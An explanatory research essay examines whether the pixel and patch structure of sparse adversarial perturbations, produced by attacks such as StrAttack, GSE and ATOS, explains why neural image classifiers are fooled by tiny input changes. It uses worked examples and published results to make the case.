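# Whether the structure of adversarial perturbations can explain the origins of adversarial examples in neural image classifiers

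## Adversarial examples and what an explanation must account for

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately changed slightly to make a machine-learning model give a wrong answer. The best-studied cases are photographs. For example, a neural network correctly labels a picture of a dog, a researcher changes the pixel values by amounts too small for a person to notice, and the network then labels the picture an ostrich. The change is called an adversarial perturbation. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013) first described the effect in deep networks. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli, 2026) surveys more than a decade of proposed explanations and finds no consensus on the cause.

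Some researchers have looked for the cause of adversarial examples in the perturbations themselves. They compute perturbations that alter only a few pixels or patches, examine where the changes fall and what they resemble, and infer which features the classifier uses and why it fails.

### The classifier as a function

A digital image is a list of numbers. In CIFAR-10, a standard dataset of photographs in ten classes, each image has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values per pixel, so it is a vector x of 3,072 numbers. Researchers usually scale these numbers to lie between 0 and 1. Networks for ImageNet, a larger dataset with a thousand classes, commonly take 150,528 numbers. The classifier is a function that maps x to one score per class, Z₁(x), Z₂(x), …, and predicts the class with the highest score. The decision boundary is the set of inputs where the top two classes tie, and an adversarial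 perturbation moves an image across it.

The gradient of the score for class c with respect to the pixels, written ∇ₓZ_c(x), is a vector with one entry for each pixel value. Each entry is the rate at which the score rises as that value increases and the others stay fixed. A small perturbation δ therefore changes the score by roughly the dot product ∇ₓZ_c(x)·δ, the sum of each gradient entry multiplied by the change in its pixel value. Training uses backpropagation to compute how to adjust a network's weights while the images stay fixed. The same procedure computes the pixel gradient with about as much computation, and an attacker uses that gradient to change the image while the weights stay fixed.

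### Measuring the size of a perturbation

"Small" can mean several things. The literature uses four measures, which it calls norms (the first is not strictly one). The ℓ0 size counts the changed values, the ℓ1 size adds up the absolute changes, the ℓ2 size is the ordinary Euclidean length, and the ℓ∞ size is the largest single change. Here are two perturbations of an imaginary image with four values:

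| Perturbation | ℓ0 | ℓ1 | ℓ2 | ℓ∞ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.3, 0, −0.4, 0) | 2 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| (0.25, −0.25, 0.25, −0.25) | 4 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.25 |

The two perturbations have the same Euclidean length, but the first is smaller by the ℓ0 and ℓ1 measures and larger by the ℓ∞ measure. A claim that a network is robust therefore means little without both the norm and the perturbation budget ε, the largest change allowed. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) includes both in its specification of robustness. The usual ℓ∞ budget for CIFAR-10 is 8/255, which lets every value change by up to 8 of the 255 brightness steps in an ordinary image file. A perturbation that changed all 3,072 values by the full 8/255 would have a Euclidean length of about 1.7, more than three times the usual ℓ2 budget of 0.5 for the same images.

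### Attacks and adversarial training

An untargeted attack succeeds if the classifier gives any wrong label, while a targeted attack must produce a particular one, such as "ostrich". Szegedy and colleagues looked for the perturbation r with the smallest ℓ2 size that, when added to an image x, makes the classifier assign x + r to a chosen class while keeping every pixel value between 0 and 1. Nobody can solve this problem exactly for a deep network, so they minimised a weighted sum of the size of r and the classifier's loss for the target label, which is high when the classifier gives that label little probability. They then searched for the weighting that gave the smallest successful perturbation. Targeted attacks generally need larger perturbations than untargeted ones. On one image dataset in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (2026), the average targeted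 perturbation had 3.8 times the mean squared error of the untargeted one at the lowest resolution and about 2.3 times at the highest.

A much quicker method came from Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. Their fast gradient sign method computes the gradient of the loss for the correct label once and moves every pixel value by ε in whichever direction raises that loss. Projected gradient descent repeats the idea in small steps:

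xᵗ⁺¹ = Π( xᵗ + α · sign(∇ₓL(xᵗ, y)) )

Here L is the loss, y the correct label and α the step size. The projection Π clips any value more than ε from the original back to that limit. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) made this the standard attack in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*. They also ran it from 100,000 random starting points around each of several images. The final losses were very similar, but the end points were far apart, with angles close to 90 degrees between them. So an ℓ∞ attack returns one of a great many perturbations that would have worked about as well, which makes it harder to infer a cause from the perturbation's shape.

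The same paper frames the defence as a contest between two optimisations:

min over θ of the average of [ max over allowed δ of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

The inner maximization is the attack, and the outer minimization trains the network's weights, θ. This procedure is called adversarial training. In practice, it perturbs each batch of images using projected gradient descent against the current network, then adjusts the weights to lower the loss on the perturbed images with their correct labels.

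Researchers measure its success by robust accuracy, the share of test images that the network still classifies correctly under attack. Since no one can check every perturbation within the budget, any measured figure is an upper bound that a better attack may lower. Most recent work uses AutoAttack, a fixed ensemble of four attacks.

### Five findings that need explaining

The most striking property of adversarial examples is how small the perturbations can be. For every image that Szegedy and colleagues tried, on every network they studied, they found a misclassified image that was hard to distinguish from the original. On AlexNet, an early ImageNet classifier, the average distortion was 0.0065 on the 0-to-1 scale, less than two brightness steps out of 255. Standard training still produces vulnerable networks. For example, a standard CIFAR-10 network that Salvatore and colleagues examined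 correctly classifies 94.78% of ordinary test images but none under attack at 8/255.

An explanation must also account for whole regions of error next to ordinary images, rather than isolated points. In *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026) took 100 CIFAR-10 test images and searched around each for the closest point on the decision boundary, then for the closest point in a direction perpendicular to the first, and so on through dozens of directions. The distance to the boundary grew slowly and smoothly. For a standard network, the perturbations became visually noticeable only past the fiftieth direction.

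Random noise of the same size as an adversarial perturbation has almost no effect. In one of the 2013 experiments, on handwritten digits, adversarial perturbations with a standard deviation of 0.062 per pixel drove a small network to 100% error, while Gaussian noise at 0.06 raised the error only from 2% to 2.2%. Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, calculated how large this gap should be. If the decision boundary is nearly flat, only about 1/√d of a random step's length lies along the shortest route to it, where d is the number of pixel values. To change the label, random noise must therefore be about √d times as long as the smallest perturbation that does so, which is a factor of 55 for CIFAR-10 and 388 for a typical ImageNet network. Franceschi (2018), in *Robustness of classifiers to uniform ℓp and Gaussian noise*, extended the analysis to other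 kinds of noise and found that the predictions held on deep image classifiers.

For a given distance to the boundary, the √d rule predicts how much less effective noise is than a well-chosen step. The rule would hold equally well for a classifier whose nearest boundary was far away, so it doesn't explain why the boundary is so near.

Perturbations also transfer, meaning that a perturbation computed on one model fools another. Szegedy and colleagues trained networks on separate halves of the digit data. Perturbations computed on a network trained on one half, scaled up to a standard deviation of 0.1, produced 43% error on a network trained on the other, while noise of that size produced less than 3%. Without the scaling, the error was 5.9%, so transfer was far from complete. Many researchers take transfer as a clue to the cause of adversarial examples. *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in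 Open Foundation Models* (2025), for instance, describes it as a sign that the fault lies in the data or the learning process more than in the parameters of any one model.

Finally, adversarial training makes classifiers more robust but usually lowers their accuracy on ordinary images. In 2017, the CIFAR-10 network that Mądry and colleagues trained this way had 87.3% accuracy on ordinary images, compared with 95.2% for the same design with standard training, and 45.8% under their strongest attack with a perturbation budget of 8/255. Both accuracies have since risen considerably, to 93.6% on ordinary images and 75.28% under attack for the most robust CIFAR-10 model listed in *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026). On ImageNet, with a smaller budget of 4/255, the best of four robust classifiers tested in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (Reznik, Sipper and colleagues,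 2026) reaches 79.7% on ordinary images and 62.3% under attack.

Bunzel found that adversarially trained CIFAR-10 models built for the 8/255 budget were, on average, 7.59 percentage points less accurate on ordinary images than standard models of the same or a related architecture. The gap was 7.92 points for exact matches alone. The comparison is imperfect because the standard models come from other people's training recipes. Two robust models in the collection also slightly beat their matched baselines, and Goodfellow and colleagues found that training on perturbed digits lowered one network's ordinary error rate from 0.94% to 0.84%. But adversarially trained models are usually less accurate on ordinary photographs, and an account of adversarial examples should explain why. It should also fit Paiton and colleagues' finding that the decision boundary was flatter and further from the images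 after adversarial training.

### Where, what and why

In *Structured Adversarial Attack*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2018) introduced StrAttack, a method that concentrates a perturbation in a few patches of the image. They remarked that little was known about the origins of adversarial examples, and concluded that the group-sparse structure of their perturbations "aids in uncovering the origins of adversarial examples". The claim to be tested combines three questions: where a perturbation falls, what pattern it contains, and why such a small change is enough to cause a misclassification.

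Where a perturbation falls in an image depends partly on the attacker's choice of norm. Suppose a score is exactly linear in four pixel values, with gradient (3, −1, 2, 1). Under an ℓ∞ budget of 0.1, the largest possible gain is 0.7, from moving all four values by 0.1, each in the direction that raises the score. Under an ℓ1 budget of 0.1, the largest possible gain is 0.3, from moving only the first value. The first perturbation covers the whole image and the second changes a single value, even though the classifier and whatever makes it vulnerable are the same in both cases.

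Even if the location of a perturbation does reveal what the classifier uses, it may not explain why such small changes fool it. In one of Xu and colleagues' examples, changes to a few patches on a goose's head are enough to make a network report a sorrel, a kind of horse. Perhaps the network identifies geese by their heads. People do too, but no faint change to the head makes them see a horse. A more robust network might depend on the same patches but need a much larger change there before it failed. The map of important regions would look alike for both networks, so it would not explain the difference in robustness between them.

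The pattern brings us somewhat closer to the cause. When the same attack changed a classification from ostrich to unicycle, the region it altered matched a unicycle's frame. If perturbations regularly contain features of the target class, we know what the added pixels contribute to the score. We would still need to explain why a barely visible trace of a frame affects the classification more than a clearly visible ostrich.

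The rival accounts all address that last question. Goodfellow and colleagues attribute adversarial examples to the network's near-linear behaviour, which lets thousands of tiny changes that each push the score the same way add up to a large one. Geometric accounts hold that natural images fill only a thin part of a space with thousands of dimensions, and that the decision boundary runs close to them in directions along which the data hardly vary. Another view is that networks learn non-robust features, patterns that predict the label across the data but are faint enough for a small perturbation to erase or reverse. Some researchers counter with adversarial bugs, examples that exploit a quirk of one trained model and involve no useful feature. *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* (Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues, 2025) attributes the vulnerability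 to the way a network represents more features than it has dimensions, which makes their directions overlap, so that changing one feature disturbs the readout of another.

These accounts are not all mutually exclusive; Stevinson and colleagues offer theirs as a complement to the others. This makes StrAttack's claim harder to support. Each account must be consistent with some pixels mattering more than others, so a perturbation that changes the important pixels is not evidence for one account over another. The perturbation's structure would help uncover the origins of adversarial examples only if it showed something that one account predicts and another does not.

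## How sparse and grouped perturbations are computed

Projected gradient descent under an ℓ∞ constraint changes almost every value in an image. To concentrate the perturbation in particular places, a researcher has to design the attack to favor changing few pixels or patches.

### Why the fewest pixels are hard to find

Ideally, a sparse attack would find the perturbation with the smallest ℓ0 size, meaning the fewest altered pixels, that changes the label. Gradient descent can't minimise this count directly because its gradient is zero almost everywhere. For example, moving an altered pixel from 0.30 to 0.31 doesn't change the count. Trying every combination of pixels is also impractical. A CIFAR-10 image has 1,024 pixels, so there are about 9.3 trillion ways to choose five of them, and the attacker would still have to search for the right colours for each choice.

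If a score were exactly linear in the pixel values, the attacker could rank the values by how far each can move the score and change them in that order. Hidden layers make such a ranking unreliable, because the effect of changing one pixel depends on the values of the others. *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (2020) proves that for multilayer perceptrons, which are plain networks with hidden layers, it is NP-complete to decide whether flipping at most k inputs can change the output when every input is 0 or 1. Checking a proposed set of k flips is easy, but no known method always finds a set that works in time that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem.

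That result concerns the worst case, and an attacker may do better against a particular network. Still, practical attacks on image classifiers rely on approximations, so the reported pixel counts are upper bounds on the minimum needed. Papers also differ in whether they count changed pixels or changed values.

### Greedy, evolutionary and linear methods

One way round the difficulty is to choose pixels greedily. Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015), in *The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings*, computed how fast the network's output F_j for each class j changes with each input value. They combined these derivatives into an adversarial saliency map, which scores every input value for a chosen target class t. The score is zero if raising the value would lower the target's output or raise the total for the other classes. Otherwise it is

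(∂F_t/∂xᵢ) · |Σ_{j≠t} ∂F_j/∂xᵢ|

A value that raises the target at rate 2 and lowers the rest at rate 3 therefore scores 2 × 3 = 6, while one that raises the target at rate 5 but also raises the rest scores 0. The attack changes high-scoring values until the classifier outputs the target label. On MNIST, a standard dataset of handwritten digits, it succeeded 97.1% of the time and changed 4.02% of the values on average, or about 32 of 784.

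Su, Vargas and Sakurai (2017), in *One Pixel Attack for Fooling Deep Neural Networks*, fixed the number of pixels to change in advance, at one in the extreme case, and searched for the best change with differential evolution, which doesn't use gradients. The one-pixel search starts with 400 random candidates, each consisting of five numbers: the pixel's two coordinates and its red, green and blue values. Each round mixes randomly chosen candidates to produce 400 new ones, and a new candidate replaces its parent only if it does better, for example by giving the target class a higher probability. The search runs for at most 100 rounds, or about 40,000 queries to the network for a single image and target.

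The usually quoted success rate of about 68% for changing one pixel in CIFAR-10 images comes from a Kaggle version of the test set, which includes rotated and blurred images and some with random bad pixels. On the original test set, the attack succeeded on 22.6%, 31.4% and 35.2% of images for three networks, and on ImageNet it succeeded on 16% for AlexNet. The attack can give the pixel any colour, so its perturbations are tiny in ℓ0 but often very large in ℓ∞.

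Modas, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2018), in *SparseFool*, returned to gradients and minimised the ℓ1 size in place of the count, which gives a sparse answer when the decision boundary is flat. Real boundaries curve, but only gently near most images, so SparseFool proceeds in rounds:

1. An ordinary ℓ2 attack finds a nearby point x_B on the boundary.
2. The difference between the gradients of the two competing classes at x_B gives a vector w perpendicular to the boundary. SparseFool then treats the boundary as the flat surface w·(x − x_B) = 0.
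3. It changes the value with the largest entry in w by just enough to reach that surface. If the value hits the end of its legal range first, SparseFool leaves it there and moves to the next largest entry.
4. If the network still gives the original label, the boundary has curved away, and the next round starts from the new point.

Suppose w = (4, 2, 1), every value in the image is 0.5, and w·x has to rise by 3. Changing the first value alone would mean raising it by 0.75, but it can rise by only 0.5 before reaching the maximum of 1, which adds 2 to w·x. Raising the second value by 0.5 adds the remaining 1, so the third value doesn't change.

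Keeping pixels within the range of values a real image can have matters more for sparse attacks than for dense ones, because sparse attacks change fewer values and must change each one by more. An ℓ1 attack without the safeguard in step 3 fooled VGG-16, an ImageNet network, on almost every image by changing 0.037% of the pixels. When Modas and colleagues clipped the results to that range, the success rate dropped to 13%.

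On a CIFAR-10 network, SparseFool changed a median of 1.27% of pixels, compared with 3.91% for the saliency-based attack. Modas and colleagues also let the evolutionary attack add pixels until it succeeded, and it needed 0.2%, or about two pixels. It took 167 seconds per image, compared with 0.7 for SparseFool, so they ran it on 100 images. But on MNIST the evolutionary attack changed 9.43% of pixels and SparseFool 1.66%, so neither method reliably finds the smallest number of pixels that would work.

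SparseFool fooled four ImageNet networks on every image, changing a median of between 0.14% and 0.29% of pixels, depending on the network. As a control, Modas and colleagues set about as many randomly chosen values to their minimum or maximum. This fooled the networks only 9.6% to 18.2% of the time, so the attack's success depended heavily on which pixels it changed.

More recent attacks get closer to the minimum. *σ-zero* (Cinà, Villani and colleagues, 2025) replaces the count with a smooth substitute that gradient descent can reduce, the sum of δᵢ²/(δᵢ² + σ) over all values, with σ = 0.001. A change of 0.5 counts as 0.996 and a change of 0.01 as 0.09. The attack also sets to zero any change below a threshold, which it raises while the image fools the network and lowers otherwise. Without this step, the smooth substitute left small changes almost everywhere.

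On four robust CIFAR-10 networks, the median σ-zero perturbation changed between 11 and 32 of an image's 3,072 values. SparseFool's medians on the same networks ranged from 69 to all 3,072, and on two of the networks it failed for more than 40% of images. A high count can therefore result from a poor search, in which case it is weak evidence about the network.

### StrAttack step by step

The methods so far treat pixels or values one at a time, and the changes they find are often scattered. To gather them into patches, StrAttack slides a square window across the image and treats each position as one patch. If the window moves by its own width each time, the patches tile the image without overlapping. On CIFAR-10, Xu and colleagues used 2 × 2 patches, which gives 256 patches of 12 values each. For ImageNet, they attacked the Inception v3 network, whose inputs have 268,203 values, and used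 13 × 13 patches, which gives 529 patches of 507 values each.

StrAttack then looks for the perturbation δ that minimises

f(x + δ, t) + γ‖δ‖₂² + τ Σ_G ‖δ_G‖₂

The first term, f, measures how far the target class t scores below the highest-scoring other class. The second is the squared ℓ2 size of the whole perturbation. The third, the group-sparsity penalty, is the sum of the ℓ2 sizes of the parts of the perturbation inside each patch G. The weights γ and τ set the balance between the terms. Separate constraints keep pixel values within the valid range and limit the change to any one value.

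Suppose a perturbation has an ℓ2 size of 1. If it lies in one patch, the penalty is τ. If it is spread evenly over four patches, each part has a size of 0.5 and the penalty is 2τ. The squared term is the same in both cases, so the sum of the two terms is lower for the single patch. Within a patch, the penalty does not encourage sparsity. For example, the changes (1, 0, 0, 0) and (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5) both have an ℓ2 size of 1, so they have the same penalty.

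Ordinary gradient descent handles this penalty badly, because a patch's ℓ2 size has a sharp corner at zero, exactly where most patches should end up. Xu and colleagues used the alternating direction method of multipliers. It keeps several copies of the perturbation, lets each copy deal with one part of the problem, and gradually forces the copies to agree. The copy that deals with the group penalty follows a shrinkage rule:

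y_G = max(0, 1 − τ / (ρ‖c_G‖₂)) · c_G

Here c_G is the change currently proposed for patch G, y_G is the change after shrinkage, and ρ controls how strongly the method pulls the copies together. Any patch whose proposed change has an ℓ2 size below τ/ρ goes to zero. Here is the rule applied to two imaginary patches of four values, with τ/ρ = 0.1:

| Patch | Proposed change | ℓ2 size | 1 − 0.1/size | After shrinkage |
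|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | (0.4, 0.3, 0.02, 0) | 0.50 | 0.8 | (0.32, 0.24, 0.016, 0) |
| Weak | (0.04, 0.04, −0.04, 0.04) | 0.08 | −0.25, so 0 | (0, 0, 0, 0) |

The strong patch shrinks by a fifth and the weak patch disappears. The change of 0.02 in the strong patch survives because its neighbours are large, while changes twice as big disappear from the weak patch. A weak patch can come back because the method keeps a running total of the disagreement between the copies. If the classifier's gradient keeps favouring a change in that patch, the proposal grows and may eventually pass the threshold.

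Finally, StrAttack drops the smallest remaining changes, fixes the positions of the rest, and optimises their values again without the group penalty.

### Results against a dense attack

Without the group penalty and the cap on single changes, StrAttack's objective is the same as that of a standard dense attack published by Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner in 2017. That makes the Carlini–Wagner attack a good baseline, although the two attacks use different optimisers. Xu and colleagues gave both attacks randomly chosen target labels, which they call the average case, and both succeeded every time:

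| Dataset | Attack | Changed values | ℓ1 | ℓ2 | ℓ∞ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Carlini–Wagner | 2,956 | 12.1 | 0.347 | 0.036 |
| CIFAR-10 | StrAttack | 487 | 7.13 | 0.353 | 0.050 |
| ImageNet | Carlini–Wagner | 263,140 | 198 | 0.679 | 0.030 |
| ImageNet | StrAttack | 52,328 | 152 | 1.06 | 0.075 |

StrAttack changed about 16% of the values in a CIFAR-10 image and 20% in an ImageNet image, while the dense attack changed more than 96% in both. On CIFAR-10 the two perturbations had almost the same ℓ2 size. On ImageNet StrAttack's perturbation was 56% larger in ℓ2 size and its largest single change was two and a half times as big, so Xu and colleagues' claim that StrAttack achieves sparsity without doing worse on the other measures doesn't hold for ImageNet. The number of values StrAttack had to change also depended on the target class, ranging on ImageNet from 14,462 for each image's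 easiest target to 80,722 for its hardest.

Deleting the smallest changes from each dense Carlini–Wagner perturbation, until it had as many changed values as StrAttack's, left only 6.7% of the adversarial examples working, so the many small changes clearly contributed to the attack.

The deleted pixels were not essential, since StrAttack fooled the same networks while leaving most pixels unchanged. The Carlini–Wagner attack searches for the smallest perturbation that crosses the decision boundary, so its results tend to lie just past it, and removing almost any part moves the image back across. Xu and colleagues also do not report re-optimising the dense perturbations after cutting them, as StrAttack does with its own. The experiment shows that an attack has to optimise for sparsity from the start, and that very different sets of pixels can fool the same network on the same image.

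### Patches without a fixed grid

StrAttack's patches have a fixed size and, in the version that gives the sparsest results, fixed positions. If an important region straddles two patches, the attack has to use both. *GSE* (Sadiku, Wagner and Pokutta, 2025) removed this fixed grid of patches. GSE stands for "group-wise sparse and explainable", where "explainable" refers to the overlap between the perturbation and saliency maps.

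GSE works in two phases. In the first, it penalises every change by the square root of its absolute size. This favours a few large changes over many small ones, and the corresponding shrinkage rule sets small changes to zero. Each pixel has its own penalty weight. After every step, GSE marks the pixels it has changed, blurs this map, and lowers the weights wherever the blurred map is above zero, while the other weights stay the same or rise. Changes to pixels next to a changed pixel are therefore penalised less, and the perturbation grows outward from where it began. In the second phase, GSE looks for a perturbation with a small ℓ2 norm that changes only the pixels whose weights have fallen.

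Sadiku and colleagues compared GSE with StrAttack on 10,000 images from each dataset. A cluster is a connected group of changed pixels. The last column counts overlapping square patches that contain at least one changed pixel, at every possible position, so neither attack gains an advantage from its own way of dividing the image. Both attacks were untargeted and succeeded on every image:

| Network | Attack | Changed pixels | Clusters | Patches touched |
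|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet20 | GSE | 41.7 | 1.66 | 177 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet20 | StrAttack | 118 | 7.50 | 428 |
| ImageNet, ResNet50 | GSE | 1,629 | 8.42 | 3,428 |
| ImageNet, ResNet50 | StrAttack | 7,265 | 15.3 | 11,693 |

The gap was much smaller for targeted attacks on the ImageNet network, where GSE changed 12,014 pixels and StrAttack changed 15,071. It was smaller still on an adversarially trained ResNet50, where GSE succeeded on 98.5% of images with 14,246 pixels and StrAttack succeeded on all of them with 16,163. The ℓ2 size of GSE's perturbations was also about nine times as large as on the standard model, so attacking the robust network required changing more of the image and changing it more strongly.

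Heshmati, Soleimani Roudi and colleagues (2025), in *A Versatile Framework for Designing Group-Sparse Adversarial Attacks*, kept the sliding window but changed what the attack pays for using a patch. In their method, ATOS (Attack Through Overlapping Sparsity), each patch adds

1 − exp(−‖δ_G‖₂² / 2σ²)

to the penalty. ATOS begins with a large σ, which makes the penalty behave like an ordinary squared ℓ2 size, and then reduces σ in stages. Once σ is small, every patch with a noticeable change costs about 1, however strong the change is. StrAttack's penalty keeps growing with the size of the change, so it weakens the strong patches too.

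The patches in ATOS also overlap. On CIFAR-10 the window is 4 × 4 pixels and moves one pixel at a time, so each pixel that isn't near the image's edge belongs to 16 patches. Changing two distant pixels affects 32 patches, but changing two side by side affects only 20. Because ATOS favours changes that affect fewer patches, the changes cluster in compact regions, which can form anywhere in the image.

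Heshmati and colleagues report 100% success for ATOS throughout. In untargeted attacks on a CIFAR-10 network, ATOS changed 15 pixels and affected 146 patches, while GSE changed 29 pixels and affected 150 patches. GSE succeeded on 98.6% of images. On ResNet152, an ImageNet network, ATOS affected fewer patches than GSE (998 against 1,392) but changed more pixels (666 against 558). When the target was the least likely class, ATOS changed fewer pixels (1,957 against 2,953) and affected fewer patches (2,261 against 5,830).

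A separate comparison with StrAttack used a version of ATOS that also keeps the largest single change small. On a vision transformer, a network that processes an image as a sequence of small squares, untargeted ATOS changed 1,249 pixels and StrAttack changed 6,111. Some of the paper's other ImageNet results list the same number for pixels and patches, which looks like a copying error.

### What the penalty contributes to the pattern

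Heshmati and colleagues also ran ATOS without patches, which shows how much of the structure comes from the penalty. In untargeted attacks on ResNet152, with no control on the strength of the changes, they applied the penalty to three different units:

| Unit that the penalty counts | Changed pixels | Changed values |
|---|---|---|
| Single colour values | 131 | 141 |
| Whole pixels | 98 | 256 |
| Overlapping 16 × 16 patches | 666 | not reported |

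All three versions fooled the network on every image. When the penalty counted values, ATOS usually changed one colour per pixel. When it counted pixels, ATOS changed two or three colours in most of the pixels it altered, since the extra colours didn't increase the penalty. When it counted patches, ATOS produced compact regions with almost seven times as many changed pixels. Evidently the network can fail without a compact region of change, so the compactness comes from the penalty.

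A group penalty can also exaggerate small differences between patches. Suppose a linear classifier takes an image with two patches, and a change of size a raises the target's score by 1.1a in the first patch and by 1.0a in the second. If the attack maximises this gain minus a²/2 for each patch, the best sizes are 1.1 and 1.0, and the two patches look almost equally important in a map of the perturbation. A group penalty with τ = 1 subtracts a further a for each patch, which reduces the best sizes to 0.1 and 0. Only the first patch is now changed, although the classifier is just 10% more sensitive to it. An untouched patch in a StrAttack image may therefore matter to the classifier almost as much as a changed one.

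The choice of patches and the pattern inside them come from the image, the target label and the classifier's gradients. With a regular grid, the penalty treats all patches alike, so it can't explain why the attack changed a goose's head rather than the background. It also depends only on the size of the change within a patch, not on which values rise and which fall.

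## Whether the changed pixels mark the features a classifier relies on

Xu and colleagues treat the patches that StrAttack changes as a guide to what the classifier uses. StrAttack changed the goose's head, but whether this shows that the network relied on the head depends on what "rely on" means.

### Sensitivity, contribution and necessity

"The classifier relies on this pixel" can mean that the score is sensitive to the pixel, so a small change to it would change the score a lot. It can also mean that the pixel accounts for part of the current score, or that the pixel is necessary, so removing it would change the answer.

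These meanings can apply to different pixels, even in a five-pixel image. Suppose a linear classifier has weights (−4, 1, 1, 1, 1) and labels an image "goose" if its score is above zero and "sorrel" otherwise. If the pixel values are (0, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5), where 0 is black and 1 is white, the score is 2 and the label is "goose".

Pixel 1 is black, so it adds −4 × 0 = 0 to the score, and the whole score of 2 comes from the other four pixels. The sparsest attack still changes pixel 1, because it is the only pixel that can change the label by itself. Raising it by 0.5 lowers the score to 0, while blackening any one of the others lowers the score only to 1.5.

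Attackers who minimise other norms would change the same image differently:

| Norm minimised | Change to pixel 1 | Change to each other pixel |
|---|---|---|
| ℓ0 | +0.5 | 0 |
| ℓ2 | +0.4 | −0.1 |
| ℓ∞ | +0.25 | −0.25 |

Each perturbation lowers the score by exactly 2, so here too the structure depends on the norm as well as on the model.

There is a further complication, because the claim that pixel 1 contributed nothing takes a black image as the starting point. A uniformly grey image, with 0.5 everywhere, scores 0. Compared with that image, the whole score of 2 comes from pixel 1 being darker than grey, and the other four pixels contribute nothing. Necessity is ambiguous in the same way, because removing a pixel means putting some other value in its place:

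| Measure | Pixel 1 | Each other pixel |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity (change in score per unit of brightness) | −4 | 1 |
| Contribution, compared with black | 0 | 0.5 |
| Contribution, compared with grey | 2 | 0 |
| Score after blackening this pixel alone | 2 | 1.5 |
| Score after greying this pixel alone | 0 | 2 |

In one sense the classifier does rely on pixel 1, because it labels the image a goose only while that pixel stays dark. But the sparse perturbation alone isn't enough to determine which sense of reliance applies. It shows where the score is sensitive, and what it shows depends on the norm the attacker chose.

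### The argument from location

The reasoning that leads from a map of changed pixels to the origins of adversarial examples has four steps:

1. Successful perturbations concentrate in a few regions.
2. Those regions coincide with the ones that matter to the classification, as a saliency map or a person would mark them.
3. The coincidence shows that the classifier relies on the features in those regions.
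4. That reliance explains why small changes fool the classifier.

Xu and colleagues' conclusion about the origins of adversarial examples needs all four steps, though they don't lay the argument out this way. The evidence gets weaker from the first step to the last.

### Whether perturbations concentrate

Much of the concentration of changes in a few pixels comes from the attacker's penalty on changing more pixels. *SAIF* (Imtiaz, Kohler and colleagues, 2022) describes a sparse attack that limits both the number of changed values and the size of each change. Without the limit on number, the attack altered every pixel in the image.

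A stronger case for concentration would come from an attack that has no penalty on location or number. Elliott, Law and Russell (2019), in *Explaining Classifiers using Adversarial Perturbations on the Perceptual Ball*, come close to providing one. They reasoned that the smallest edit that stops a network reporting a bird ought to alter the bird, and noted that ordinary adversarial perturbations don't stay on the object. Their attack looks for a changed image x′ that minimises

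(M(x′) − T)² + λ′ Σ_l ‖C_l(x′) − C_l(x)‖₂² + λ‖x′ − x‖₂²

M is the margin by which the original class leads the best of the others. In most tests T was −2, so the first term pushed M down until the original class trailed by 2. C_l(x) is the list of activations in layer l of the network. The middle term penalises any change in those activations, which confines x′ to a "perceptual ball" of images that produce similar activations in the network's inner layers.

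This formula does not refer to position in the image, but the perturbation became more compact and fitted the object better as the penalty covered more layers. This suggests that the concentration is not always an artefact of counting pixels or patches. It still depends on the penalty, since scattered perturbations fool the same networks just as well.

### Saliency maps and the interpretability score

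To test whether the changed regions matter to the classification, Xu and colleagues compared them with two kinds of saliency map. The first measures how sensitive the class scores are to each pixel, and is the adversarial saliency map that Papernot and colleagues used to choose pixels for their greedy attack. Summing over a thousand ImageNet classes takes a lot of computation, so the StrAttack version compares only the target class t and the original class t₀. It multiplies the rate at which raising a pixel's value increases the target's score by the rate at which this decreases the original's score, and gives zero unless both happen.

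The other is the class activation map, which comes from the last convolutional layer. There the network represents the image as a coarse grid of positions, and at each position it holds one activation for each of many learned pattern detectors, known as channels. The map for class c at position (i, j) is

CAM_c(i, j) = Σ_k w_k^c · f_k(i, j)

where f_k is the activation of channel k and w_k^c is the weight that class c gives to that channel. If one channel has activation 3 and weight 2 at some position, and another has activation 1 and weight −1, the map's value there is 5. In networks that average each channel over the grid before classifying, adding up the map gives the class score, apart from constants. The class activation map therefore measures contribution. It is also coarse. The grid in Inception v3 is 8 × 8, so each cell stands for a block of the image about 37 pixels wide.

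The interpretability score reduces the comparison between map and perturbation to one number. A threshold turns the map into a mask B, with 1 at the highest-ranked pixels and 0 elsewhere, and the score is

IS(δ) = ‖B ∘ δ‖₂ / ‖δ‖₂

where ∘ means multiplying entry by entry. If the part of a perturbation inside the mask has an ℓ2 size of 0.3 and the part outside has 0.4, the whole has a size of 0.5 and the score is 0.6. A score of 1 means that the whole perturbation lies inside the mask.

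With class activation maps, StrAttack averaged 0.77 on 500 ImageNet examples and the dense Carlini–Wagner attack averaged 0.65. Squaring a score gives the share of the perturbation's squared size that falls inside the mask, which is about 59% for StrAttack and 42% for Carlini–Wagner. The score also depends on the size of the mask. A perturbation of equal strength everywhere would score √0.3, or about 0.55, on a mask covering 30% of the image, the coverage the same group used in a later study. If the masks here were similar, both attacks changed the marked regions more strongly than the rest of the image, and the difference was larger for StrAttack.

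StrAttack also scored slightly higher than Carlini–Wagner when the score used the adversarial saliency map. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that the difference doesn't look significant, but note that StrAttack achieves its score with far fewer changed pixels. Newer attacks do better on this score. In targeted attacks on 1,000 images from each of CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, Sadiku and colleagues found that GSE scored higher than StrAttack, especially when the mask kept only the highest-ranked pixels. Heshmati and colleagues found the same for ATOS on every model they compared, although on CIFAR-10 a much slower attack called Homotopy scored about as well as ATOS.

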